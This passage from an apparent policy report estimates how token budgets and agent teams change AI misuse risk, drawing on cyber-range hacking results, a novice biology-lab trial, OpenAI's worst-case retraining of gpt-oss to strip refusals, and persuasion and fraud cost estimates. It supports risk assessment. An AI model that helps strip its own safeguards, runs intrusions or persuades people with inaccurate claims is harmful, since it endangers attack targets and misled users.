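The exercises above each test a narrow skill. AISI also built two larger simulations, called cyber ranges, in which a model must carry out a long sequence of steps across a network. One of them, "The Last Ones", imitates a 32-step attack on a company and would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

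With up to 100 million tokens per run, a later version of Mythos Preview finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The same version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish the second range, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. With only ten attempts each, these success rates are uncertain. The 95% Wilson confidence interval is about 31% to 83% for 6 successes in 10, and about 11% to 60% for 3 in 10.

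More tokens helped some models much more than others. McFadyen and colleagues ran five models five times each on the hacking task "The Last Ones". Three were still improving at 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5, the oldest, levelled off, apparently because it lacked the ability to go further. Mythos Preview levelled off after completing most of the steps. Someone who held only the weights of a model like Sonnet 4.5 would gain little by renting more chips for this task.

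At the price of $5 per million tokens assumed in earlier examples, a full run costs $500. If a model succeeds three times in ten, each success costs about $1,700. A casual user wouldn't spend that much on an experiment, but a criminal group could easily afford it.

A real intrusion would be harder, because the ranges are small networks without defenders and the model starts with access to the network. RAND, an American research organisation, calls for tests with active defenders for this reason in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, and AISI is adding active defences to its own tests. RAND also saw one model use progress that a different model had already made on the same target, which saved time and money. A failed attempt may therefore help a later one if nobody repairs the damage, or may ruin it if the defender reacts.

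A large budget for repeated attempts is worth much less to an attacker when a defender is watching. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and after each failure there is a 50% chance that the defender shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker with unlimited money then succeeds only 46% of the time (0.3/0.65). If the chance of success per attempt is 5%, the figure drops to about 10%. On an undefended network, unlimited attempts at either rate would eventually succeed. A model that succeeds on the first try is therefore worth more against a watchful target. None of AISI's tests measure how often a real defender would notice an attack.

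### Small budgets and targets that reset

A year earlier, a Princeton-led team had examined this difference between targets with far less computation. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) distinguished targets that an attacker can reset, such as a file on the attacker's own machine, from live systems that keep a record of earlier attempts. They tested the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B-Coder on 36 exercises from a contest for high-school students. In a single attempt of up to 20 rounds, the model solved 58% of the exercises on average.

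The researchers then asked how much an attacker could improve this result with 8 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s, a type of data-centre chip. Renting that much computing time cost less than $36, or about a dollar for each of the 36 exercises. When the attacker could reset the target, the best method raised the success rate by more than 40% in relative terms, from 58% to at least 81%. That is eight or nine more exercises solved.

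Some of the gain comes from the scoring. The 58% is the average for one attempt, while the higher figure counts an exercise as solved if any of several attempts solves it. The budget covered up to 33 plain repetitions, or up to 15 attempts in which the model revised its own instructions after each failure. Revising the instructions worked better, so the benefit came from more than repetition.

For targets that cannot be reset, Wei and colleagues scored a single attempt. Giving the model more rounds stopped helping at 40, after about 2.5 GPU-hours. The model often got stuck and repeated the same command. Because they held the weights, they could also retrain it on 33 of its own successful attempts at other exercises. This improved its results on the test set and took 7.1 of the 8 GPU-hours. *The “Bubble” of Risk*, Wei's summary for general readers, concludes that tests of an unmodified model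 give an incomplete picture.

The model and the exercises are modest by 2026 standards, so the result is weak evidence about difficult targets. It does show that tens of dollars can buy a useful increase in inference compute. A limit on renting large clusters would not prevent an experiment of this size.

### Where more computation helped little or did harm

Until late 2025, a larger token budget often made little difference, even in hacking. AISI reports that many earlier models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their progress, failed to recover from mistakes and planned poorly over long periods. Similar limits may still affect newer agents. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measured how agents' solutions to programming contests improved as they used more tokens. After the first few rounds of compaction, continuing a long run improved the solution no faster than repeatedly starting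 afresh and keeping the best result. Human contestants improved faster, which suggests that the agents learned less from a long session than people do.

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on subjects outside hacking as well. They compared the budgets that testers usually allow with much larger ones.

| Test | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
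| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks by typed command | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench | Medical conversations | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points on its own scale |

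The gains in software were small partly because the usual token budgets are already large. AISI found that performance on the two software tests rose by about 25% between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The gain on FrontierMath varied widely between models and was measured on only 12 problems.

HealthBench is a clearer exception, because its scores hardly moved when the token budget grew by a factor of 625. Doctors wrote the scoring criteria for its conversations, and models must answer from their own knowledge, without tools. All six models levelled off within the usual budget. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have reached the limits of their knowledge, or that the automatic grader or the scaffold may have hidden further gains. If missing knowledge is the reason, more tokens would not improve the medical advice, and a user would need a better model.

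Models scored higher on HealthBench when they could submit several answers and the researchers picked the best one afterwards with the grader's help. Scores fell when the researchers counted only the first or last answer, because models often reached a good answer and then moved away from it. A user without a grader would not know when to stop.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) showed that longer reasoning can even lower accuracy, using tasks designed to produce this effect. One task mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant mathematical statements and asks how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 answered almost perfectly with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to around 85–90% as it reasoned for longer. With five distracting statements and models free to choose how long to reason, the accuracy of the open-weight model DeepSeek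 R1 fell from 70% on its shortest answers to 30% on its longest.

Opus 4 also did worse when the researchers instructed it to think for longer, so the extra reasoning probably did harm. R1 did not show the same pattern when given that instruction, and may simply have written more when it was already going wrong. Gema and colleagues found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests. Their results are a reason not to assume that more reasoning always helps, but they don't contradict the gains in hacking, because the study tested 2025 models on short puzzles without tools.

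A likely reason for the difference between subjects is that models can check their work more easily in some than in others. McFadyen and colleagues tested this more directly than a comparison of hacking with medicine can, since those two subjects differ in many other ways. They gave the same models the same questions twice, once with software that reported whether each submitted answer was correct and once with software that only confirmed receipt. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions raised scores by 25.2 percentage points with this feedback and 9.3 without it. Feedback made a smaller but significant difference on SWE-Bench Pro. It made no significant difference on FrontierMath or TerminalBench, where models could already run code to test their answers.

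## Experiments that compare many agents with one

A person with 100 million tokens can use them all on one agent or divide them among many. AISI distinguishes serial use of a token budget, in which one agent explores and corrects its mistakes over a long run, from parallel use, in which several shorter attempts raise the chance that one succeeds. Agents that run in parallel can also cooperate by dividing a job or checking each other's work. If cooperating agents can do things that a single agent cannot do with the same number of tokens, then running agents at scale is a separate capability, which people who have the weights but lack chips would not have. If running many agents is just another way to use tokens, the experiments on token budgets already cover most of the risk.

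### Repeated attempts

The simplest way to use many agents is to give them all the same task and keep whichever attempt works. If a model succeeds in one attempt with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. When attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the odds of another, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

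1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 1% and k = 100, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is the 63% given earlier. A 50% chance of at least one success requires 69 attempts.

A single agent can make the attempts one after another and stop when it succeeds, which takes about 63 attempts on average if the limit is 100. Running 100 independent copies at once gives the same chance of success much sooner, but the attacker may have to pay for the tokens used by all of them.

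The formula overestimates success when attempts share a weakness, because an average success rate can include targets that the model never breaks. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance against one target in ten and no chance against the rest. The average success rate is 1%, but 100 attempts on a randomly chosen target have only about a 10% chance of breaking it. A second model that fails on different targets would help more than additional copies of the first.

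The attacker also has to recognise a correct answer. If one answer in 100 is correct and nobody can tell which, choosing at random gives a 1% chance of being right, the same as a single attempt. An imperfect checker improves those odds, but only to a limit. If it accepts every correct answer and 5% of the wrong ones, 100 attempts produce, on average, one correct answer and about five wrong ones that pass the check. An accepted answer then has only a 17% chance of being correct, and more attempts don't change that. The problem is much greater for untried laboratory protocols than for exploits, which are easy to test.

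Repeated attempts also help less when failures alert the target, as in the earlier example of a watched network. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 63%. Even a 1% chance of being shut out after each failure lowers that to 44%.

### Teams and single agents on equal budgets

Cooperation might overcome some of these limits, since agents that share their findings need not repeat the same mistakes. Researchers have to hold the budget constant to measure its effect. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In an independent team, agents work alone and software joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a lead agent assigns the work and reviews the results. In a decentralised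 team, members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also lets members talk to one another.

The table shows average success rates for the single agent and for the best and worst team on each test.

| Test | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | 63.1% | about 55% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | 34.7% | about 21% |
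| WorkBench (office tasks) | 62.9% | 66.4% | about 56% |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks by typed command) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | 51.1% | 44.4% |
| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 56.8% | 34.6% | 17.0% |

Across all the tests and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than a single agent on average, but results ranged from an 81% relative improvement in finance to a 70% decline in planning. The financial questions divide easily: one agent can read news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. In the planning test, making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. In one example, a single agent looked up the recipe for a wall and placed the stone. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to make the wall, though only the third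 job was necessary. Messages between the agents used tokens that a single agent would have used on the task.

The independent teams had the worst average results, but this does not contradict the formula for repeated attempts, because the software in this experiment merged good and bad answers, while an attacker who makes many attempts keeps one that works. On average, teams whose members reviewed each other's work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than a single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more.

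Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent succeeded on more than about 45% of tasks, presumably because there was less left to gain while the overhead of coordination stayed the same. If this holds elsewhere, teams will help less as models improve. The threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from a statistical model that explained 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and two of the six tests used only 20 tasks per configuration.

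Larger teams brought diminishing returns. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash performed best with seven, and decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro performed best with fewer. Across the team designs, the total number of turns grew roughly as the number of agents to the power of 1.7, so doubling a large team would more than triple the turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit in application development. Each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, but total token use kept rising as the team grew.

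Kim and colleagues gave teams and single agents the same overall allowance, but the teams took 1.6 to 6.2 times as many turns, and single agents achieved 1.6 to 5 times as many successes per token. The limits were probably equal, but the teams probably used more tokens. If so, the teams did no better on average despite using more. The small scale of the experiments is a larger problem for assessing misuse. The average trial used only 4,800 tokens, while the hacking experiments that varied the token budget allowed about 10,000 times as many.

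### Why one agent often does as well

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, offer a theoretical reason to expect little from teams. Suppose one agent has all the relevant material, C, and passes a message, M, to a second agent that must find the answer, Y. By a theorem called the data processing inequality,

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A message written from the material cannot contain more information about the answer than the material itself. An agent that made perfect use of C could therefore do at least as well as one that saw only M.

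Tran and Kiela compared single agents with teams on questions that require several linked facts, using two open-weight models and two versions of Gemini 2.5. Five kinds of team received the same number of thinking tokens as a single agent, not counting the question or the final answer. With 500 thinking tokens, the single agent answered 39.0% of questions correctly on average, while teams whose members debated answered 38.0%. With 100 tokens, the debating teams led by 37.0% to 29.0%, but Tran and Kiela regard that budget as too small for useful reasoning. They report that at every budget above 100 tokens, a single agent was the best system or statistically indistinguishable from the best. The comparison is less controlled for Gemini, because the service did not reliably use the number of thinking tokens they requested.

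The theorem doesn't rule out an advantage for teams in practice. Models use long or cluttered material badly, and a team that filters it may work better than one agent that tries to read everything. The theorem also considers only the information available, not the amount of computation needed to find the answer. Both limits matter for hacking. Very long runs already depend on compaction, so a team might have an advantage in long intrusions.

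### Gains when the team spends more

Teams of agents look stronger in comparisons that don't hold the budget constant. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that divides a research question among several sub-agents and combines their findings. When Claude Opus 4 led sub-agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, the system scored 90.2% higher than Opus 4 alone on the company's internal test. When asked for the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, the team divided the list and found the answers, while a single agent searched slowly and failed.

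The team also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system used about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as the single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". This evidence is a correlation across the company's own tests, but Anthropic had a commercial reason to credit the design instead.

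Anthropic also found that replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 improved results more than doubling the older model's token budget did. Better weights can therefore improve web research more than extra inference can, as is also true of hacking.

Anthropic considers teams of agents a poor fit for work in which all the agents need the same context or depend heavily on one another, and it puts most programming in this group. Early versions of its system started 50 sub-agents for simple questions, and the sub-agents distracted one another with updates. Well-organised parallel work could still cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. A criminal group collecting information on thousands of companies could easily divide the work among agents, unlike someone attempting one long intrusion.

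### Agent swarms in open-weight models

Coordination is a concern for released weights as well as closed models, because Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, has trained open-weight models to do it. The technical report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes an "Agent Swarm", in which a lead agent decides how to divide a task, creates sub-agents and runs them side by side. Moonshot trained the lead agent by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results, while keeping the sub-agents fixed. The lead agent tended to do everything alone unless it was given an extra reward for creating sub-agents, so Moonshot added one. It also added a reward for sub-agents that completed their jobs, so that the lead agent would not start useless ones, and gradually removed both extra rewards during training.

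The company then released the weights of the trained model. Someone who downloads them still needs software that starts the sub-agents, gives them tools and returns their findings, but programmers outside the company can write it. In *SwarmBench*, Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a simple version of this software and put ten models in charge of the same pool of sub-agents. Kimi K2.5 ran more sub-agents at once than any other model.

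Kimi K2.5 came ninth, with an average score of 32.8 over eight kinds of task, including web research, file downloads and fault diagnosis. GPT-5.4, a closed model, led with 50.5, and the best open-weight model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 40.6. Gao and colleagues found that models were worst at combining the sub-agents' results into a final answer. On five of the eight tasks, spending more did not reliably improve the score, and weak lead agents often cost more and achieved less. The test suggests that starting many agents is much easier than making good use of them, though Kimi K2.5 may do better in the software on which Moonshot trained it.

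Moonshot's own results are more favourable. On BrowseComp, Kimi K2.5 scored 60.6% as a single agent and 78.4% as a swarm. However, a single agent that discarded its old record when it ran out of room scored 74.9%, so most of the improvement did not require a team. On WideSearch, a test of collecting many facts, the single agent scored 72.7% and the swarm 79.0%, and the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

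These gains need not have come at equal cost, because Moonshot limited what it calls critical steps, not the total number of steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (lead agent's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

If the lead agent takes one step to start 50 sub-agents and each of them takes 20 steps, the job counts as 21 critical steps, although the agents take 1,001 steps in total. The number of critical steps is a good guide to waiting time but a poor guide to cost.

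Moonshot has since enlarged the swarm. According to the news site Claw Times, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, can run up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps, up from 100 and 1,500 in K2.5. Machine Herald (2026), a site with AI-written articles, notes that some outlets describe the 4,000 steps as a total, which would allow about 13 per agent, while others describe them as a limit for each agent, which would allow 1.2 million altogether. Machine Herald also quotes the *South China Morning Post* on how little independent checking the model's claimed abilities have had.

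The next model's results weaken the case for treating the swarm as a separate ability. According to Kimi's July 2026 announcement, K3, another open-weight model, scored 91.2% on BrowseComp, or 90.4% without software to manage its record. The notes on the test mention no sub-agents. If K3 worked alone, one agent with better weights and a million-token context window outperformed the swarm of a few months earlier by 12 points. The comparison is loose because the models may have used different numbers of tokens.

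### Combining different open models

Models can also succeed in combination where each fails alone, even without coordinating. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different, which increases open-weight hacking capabilities* (Lebovic, 2026) tested models on ten simulated systems, including a bank and a camera, each with a flaw to find and exploit. DeepSeek v4 Pro was weaker overall than GLM 5.1, another open-weight model, but approached the systems differently. Taking the better of their two scores on each system gave a combined score that matched Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger closed model.

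The pair could use up to 50 million tokens per system, twice the 25 million allowed for Opus. Lebovic considers this fair because of the price. One full pass through the scenarios cost $3.57 with DeepSeek and $129.24 with Opus, so an attacker could make 36 passes with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus. Running the pair costs more than running DeepSeek alone because it also includes GLM.

The test had only ten scenarios, and Lebovic does not report how many times the runs were repeated, so a single lucky success could change the comparison. Running the same model twice can also produce a similar gain. If a model has an independent 50% chance on each of ten scenarios, it solves an average of five in one run and 7.5 in at least one of two runs. Lebovic does not report a second pass with GLM or Opus, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the models' differences and how much from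 the extra attempts. The result is good evidence that cheap open-weight models can be useful together, but weak evidence that they equal the closed model.

Better weights were still necessary. DeepSeek v3.2, the previous generation, made no real progress on the same test, and the smaller DeepSeek v4 Flash never achieved a full exploit. Many more runs of either model would presumably have helped little.

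DeepSeek and GLM never exchanged a message, and active cooperation between different models may work less well. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of the stronger model alone, while teams without one gained 2 points, mostly because of their stronger member. Kim and colleagues also found that strong sub-agents mattered more than a strong lead agent. If the same is true of hacking, an attacker would gain little from having a powerful hosted model plan work that weak open-weight models had to carry out.

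### How much depends on the surrounding software

Some of the apparent benefit of using many agents may come from the software that directs them. The security news outlet SC Media reports a test by Semgrep, which makes tools for finding flaws in code. Models had to find places where an application fails to check whether a user may open a particular record. Semgrep scored them by F1, which combines the share of real flaws a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 39% with a plain instruction, and the best Claude model in Anthropic's programming tool scored 37%. With Semgrep's software, which lists the parts of the application open to attack and points the model at each, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 53% and GPT-5.5 scored 61%.

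The best Claude result without that software was 37%, so the software raised the score of Opus 4.8 by at least 16 points. With simple instructions, GLM and Claude were only two points apart. Semgrep cautions that this was one run on one dataset and one type of flaw. The company also has an interest in showing that software like its own matters. Finding a possible flaw is also easier than exploiting it. Drew Dennison, Semgrep's co-founder, told SC Media that no open-weight model was close to Claude Mythos at turning suspected flaws into working exploits.

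Good software takes money and skill to write, but once somebody publishes it, others can use it with any suitable weights. It may also reduce the inference a job needs by directing the model to the right place. Limits on chips don't stop such software from spreading.

### A separate capability or a way to spend a budget

Using many agents would count as a separate capability if a team could do something that one agent could not do with the same number of tokens and a reasonable amount of time. The financial test comes closest to showing this, since teams raised success from 35% to as much as 63% with the same token limit. How a system uses its tokens therefore matters when a job divides well. But in most of the controlled comparisons, teams gained little or did worse, and the larger gains that developers report came with more tokens or without a check on total token use.

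Present evidence suggests that running multiple agents is mainly a way to use a budget, and that it suits broad searches and urgent work. This conclusion is fairly secure for short tasks and questions with known answers. It is much less secure for serious hacking, because none of these studies compared a team with a single agent on a long intrusion with equal budgets, and none used close to the roughly 1,200 agents involved in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The studies also didn't test teams on biological weapons or persuasion.

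If the conclusion holds, a shortage of chips would mainly slow a swarm rather than disable it. Someone with the weights and hardware for one agent can run 100 sub-agents one after another and pass their findings to the lead agent at the end. This uses about as many tokens as running them all at once but takes much longer. The delay could stop an attacker who must exploit a flaw before someone fixes it, or who wants to strike many targets at once. It would matter far less to someone with months to prepare a single attack.

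## Studies of biology, persuasion and research, and how much inference each harm needs

For harms other than hacking, researchers have rarely measured how success changes with the token budget. The formula n × c/p still gives a way to sort these harms. A shortage of chips can hold an attacker back if one success takes a lot of inference (c/p is large) or if serious harm takes many successes (n is large). If both are small, someone with the weights and ordinary hardware can already get most of the help that compute offers.

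### A laboratory trial with novices

Biological weapons are the standard example of a harm that needs only one success, because a single release of a pathogen that spreads from person to person could kill millions. A model can explain a laboratory technique, but the user still has to carry it out, and much of the skill this takes is hard to put into words.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to measure how much models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials and without being taught the techniques. The researchers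 randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, which was the main outcome. Chance could easily produce that difference. The clearest sign of a benefit came in cell culture (keeping cells alive and growing), where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, against 55.3% of those without. This difference fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. People with models also tended to get further before they failed, and a larger share of them completed 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

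After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that access to AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes a moderate disadvantage, no effect and more than a doubling. Using the same model, they estimated a gain of only 1.32 times for the three core tasks together, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. Three independent gains of 1.42 would have made the whole sequence almost three times as likely to succeed.

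The trial is better evidence against a large effect than against a moderate one. Its designers expected 18.8% of people without models and 40.4% of people with them to finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

### How much inference the novices used

Over the eight weeks, participants with models each used from almost no tokens to 1.4 million. At the $5 per million assumed in earlier examples, the heaviest user's tokens would have cost $7. Even if the model's rereading of earlier messages multiplied the total by ten, the cost would have been $70. AISI allowed about 35 times the heaviest user's 1.4 million tokens for one attempt at one exercise in its hacking experiments.

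The trial therefore measured conversational help that used little inference compute. Participants who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at cell culture. The estimated odds ratio was 1.39, but the interval ran from 0.71 to 2.73, and people chose their own level of use, so those who struggled may have asked more questions. A direct test would randomly assign novices to different token budgets, which Hong and colleagues did not do. Their trial cannot show whether an agent that used 50 million tokens per question would have helped more.

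Both groups of participants named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because a video can show what a technique looks like. Longer reasoning would not supply that. In molecular cloning, however, the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A better model might avoid these mistakes, as might one with the time and software to check its answers.

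The trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, because the organisers supplied an equipped laboratory and split the process into separate exercises. But the models it tested are now more than a year old.

### Extra inference and retraining in OpenAI's worst-case study

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI studied how dangerous gpt-oss-120b could become once its weights were public. In one experiment, they varied the amount of inference used on biological questions. Several copies of the model independently answered the same multiple-choice questions about troubleshooting and practical knowledge relevant to biological threats, and the most common answer counted. Adding more copies did not improve the score.

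A vote among many copies of a model corrects random mistakes but not consistent ones. Suppose the model gets 60% of questions right on average. If it has a 60% chance on every question, the vote will almost always be right. If it always answers the same 60% of questions correctly and always makes the same mistake on each of the others, the vote stays at 60%. The flat result looks more like the second case, and it fits the researchers' remark that many harmful capabilities come from combining knowledge about the world rather than from reasoning. There was also limited room for improvement, because the best models on this test scored within five percentage points of the estimate for human experts, according to Zhang.

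Voting is a weak way to use extra inference, because the copies don't criticise each other's answers or test them in a laboratory. In the same study, repeated attempts at hacking exercises did keep raising the chance of at least one success.

Changes to the weights and access to the web helped much more. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of chip time. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests until it almost never refused, then trained it to answer biology questions using a web browser. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it refused less often. The retrained model beat the closed model o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four main tests and scored lower on the other three. It was also worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols.

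The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the retrained model did not reach "High" capability. In biology, "High" means a model could give novices meaningful help with creating a known threat. The conclusion also covers chemical weapons, but the four main tests concern biology, so the evidence on chemistry is thinner.

OpenAI was judging its own product, and the results contributed to its decision to release the weights. It also did not retrain rival open-weight models, so it probably underestimated what they could do.

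In this scenario, the attacker pays a large amount once, to retrain the model. Anyone with a copy of the retrained weights could then ask the model questions for a few dollars. Limits on renting chips might prevent the retraining but would do little to restrict later use.

### One attack and a small bill

An attacker who needs only advice might spend very little on inference, as in the earlier example of 200 questions for $5. The token counts in the novice trial are consistent with this. A thousand would-be attackers who each used as many tokens as the trial's heaviest user would spend $7,000 in total. The price of inference would have to rise enormously to deter someone who also had to equip a laboratory.

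*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates the harm from releasing models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make biological weapons. It does not discuss inference costs. The author guesses that releasing the weights of such models, rather than keeping them behind good safeguards, would cause about 100,000 deaths a year in expectation. COVID-19 killed around 30 million people, and the author thinks release would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so the other 70,000 or so would have to come from a larger increase in probability or from deadlier pandemics.

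The estimate is a personal judgement and depends heavily on how many somewhat competent people want to carry out such an attack. It also applies only to models above the stated level of ability. The author thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3 was above that level when used skilfully. Participants in the novice trial could use o3 and gained no large advantage, which is some evidence that it was below that level, at least for beginners.

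The author does not campaign against releasing such models, because open weights also help outside researchers study larger dangers from later AI systems. The post recommends stricter screening of DNA orders and leaving dangerous virology out of training data. The author thinks screening could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, while leaving out the data might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three. Both measures could work against someone with plenty of computing power, although a determined attacker could retrain a model on the missing data.

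A person probably needs about as much advice for chemical weapons as for biological ones. But chemicals do not multiply or spread from person to person as a virus does, so a successful chemical attack would usually do less damage.

States and other well-funded groups may get more from a model than the novices in the trial did, because trained scientists can recognise a wrong answer and ask better questions. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. The company had made a similar statement about the earlier Opus 4 and people with basic technical backgrounds. Neither statement shows that the models do help, and Anthropic warned that it might soon be unable to rule out the next level of danger by testing. A state programme can also pay for very long runs,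 and a compute restriction would affect it only by denying chips to a government.

### Persuasion

Most political influence requires persuading many people, since one changed mind rarely alters an election. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive a single conversation can be, with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. The median discussion lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject.

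The table shows how far each group of people shifted opinions compared with the control, and how much further the AI models shifted them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

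The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later let 43 of them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the AI's lead to 4.1 points but did not significantly improve the debaters' own results.

The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. Its messages averaged 294 words and began arriving in under a second, whereas debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points, and it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups in the first two experiments, the average number of claims accounted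 for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and inaccurate claims seemed to work about as well as accurate ones. Because the restriction changed length and speed together, their separate effects are unknown.

More output therefore made the AI more persuasive, but the extra text costs very little. Six or seven replies of 294 words come to about 2,500 tokens, compared with fewer than 500 for the restricted version, a difference of about one cent at $5 per million tokens. If the model rereads the discussion before every reply, a full conversation might take 10,000 tokens, or five cents, not counting any hidden reasoning.

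### Mass influence

At that rate, a million conversations would use 10 billion tokens and cost $50,000. The audience's time would be harder to obtain. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, or £2.80 for 14 minutes, which would come to £2.8 million for a million people. A political campaign might not pay its audience, but it still has to reach people and keep them in a long discussion. The researchers point out that online platforms verify users, that people have limited attention, and that the number of people who see a message often matters more than how persuasive it is.

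The effects also fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, after a median of ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Lasting influence might require repeated conversations, but the researchers did not test whether repetition makes the effect grow.

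These figures suggest that tokens are not scarcer than people's attention. If they were, a compute restriction would reduce mass persuasion roughly in proportion, as with the fraudulent emails in the earlier example.

The study provides less evidence about how much access to weights matters, because all the persuaders were closed models. If persuasion depends mainly on producing many relevant claims, a good open-weight model might do nearly as well, in which case banning a user from a hosted service would achieve little. This is an inference from the proposed mechanism, and a direct comparison of open and closed models could prove it wrong.

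### Fraud

Hackenburg and colleagues' fourth experiment comes closer to fraud because it involved real money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control, while professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the same charity.

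The experiment shows that a model can change what people do as well as the opinions they state, but it is weak evidence about scams, because a well-known charity asking for part of a small bonus is very different from a criminal asking a stranger for savings. Still, the researchers suggest that AI could remove a traditional limit on scams, the number of people available to run them.

In an invented example, a fraudster uses a model to message 100 people. Ninety-nine stop replying after ten messages from the model, and one sends money after 250. Each exchange adds 200 tokens to the conversation, and the model processes the whole conversation again before every reply. The short conversations therefore take 11,000 tokens each and the long one about 6.3 million, for a total of about 7.4 million tokens, or $37. If the victim loses $1,000, the fraud would remain profitable even if inference cost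 ten times as much.

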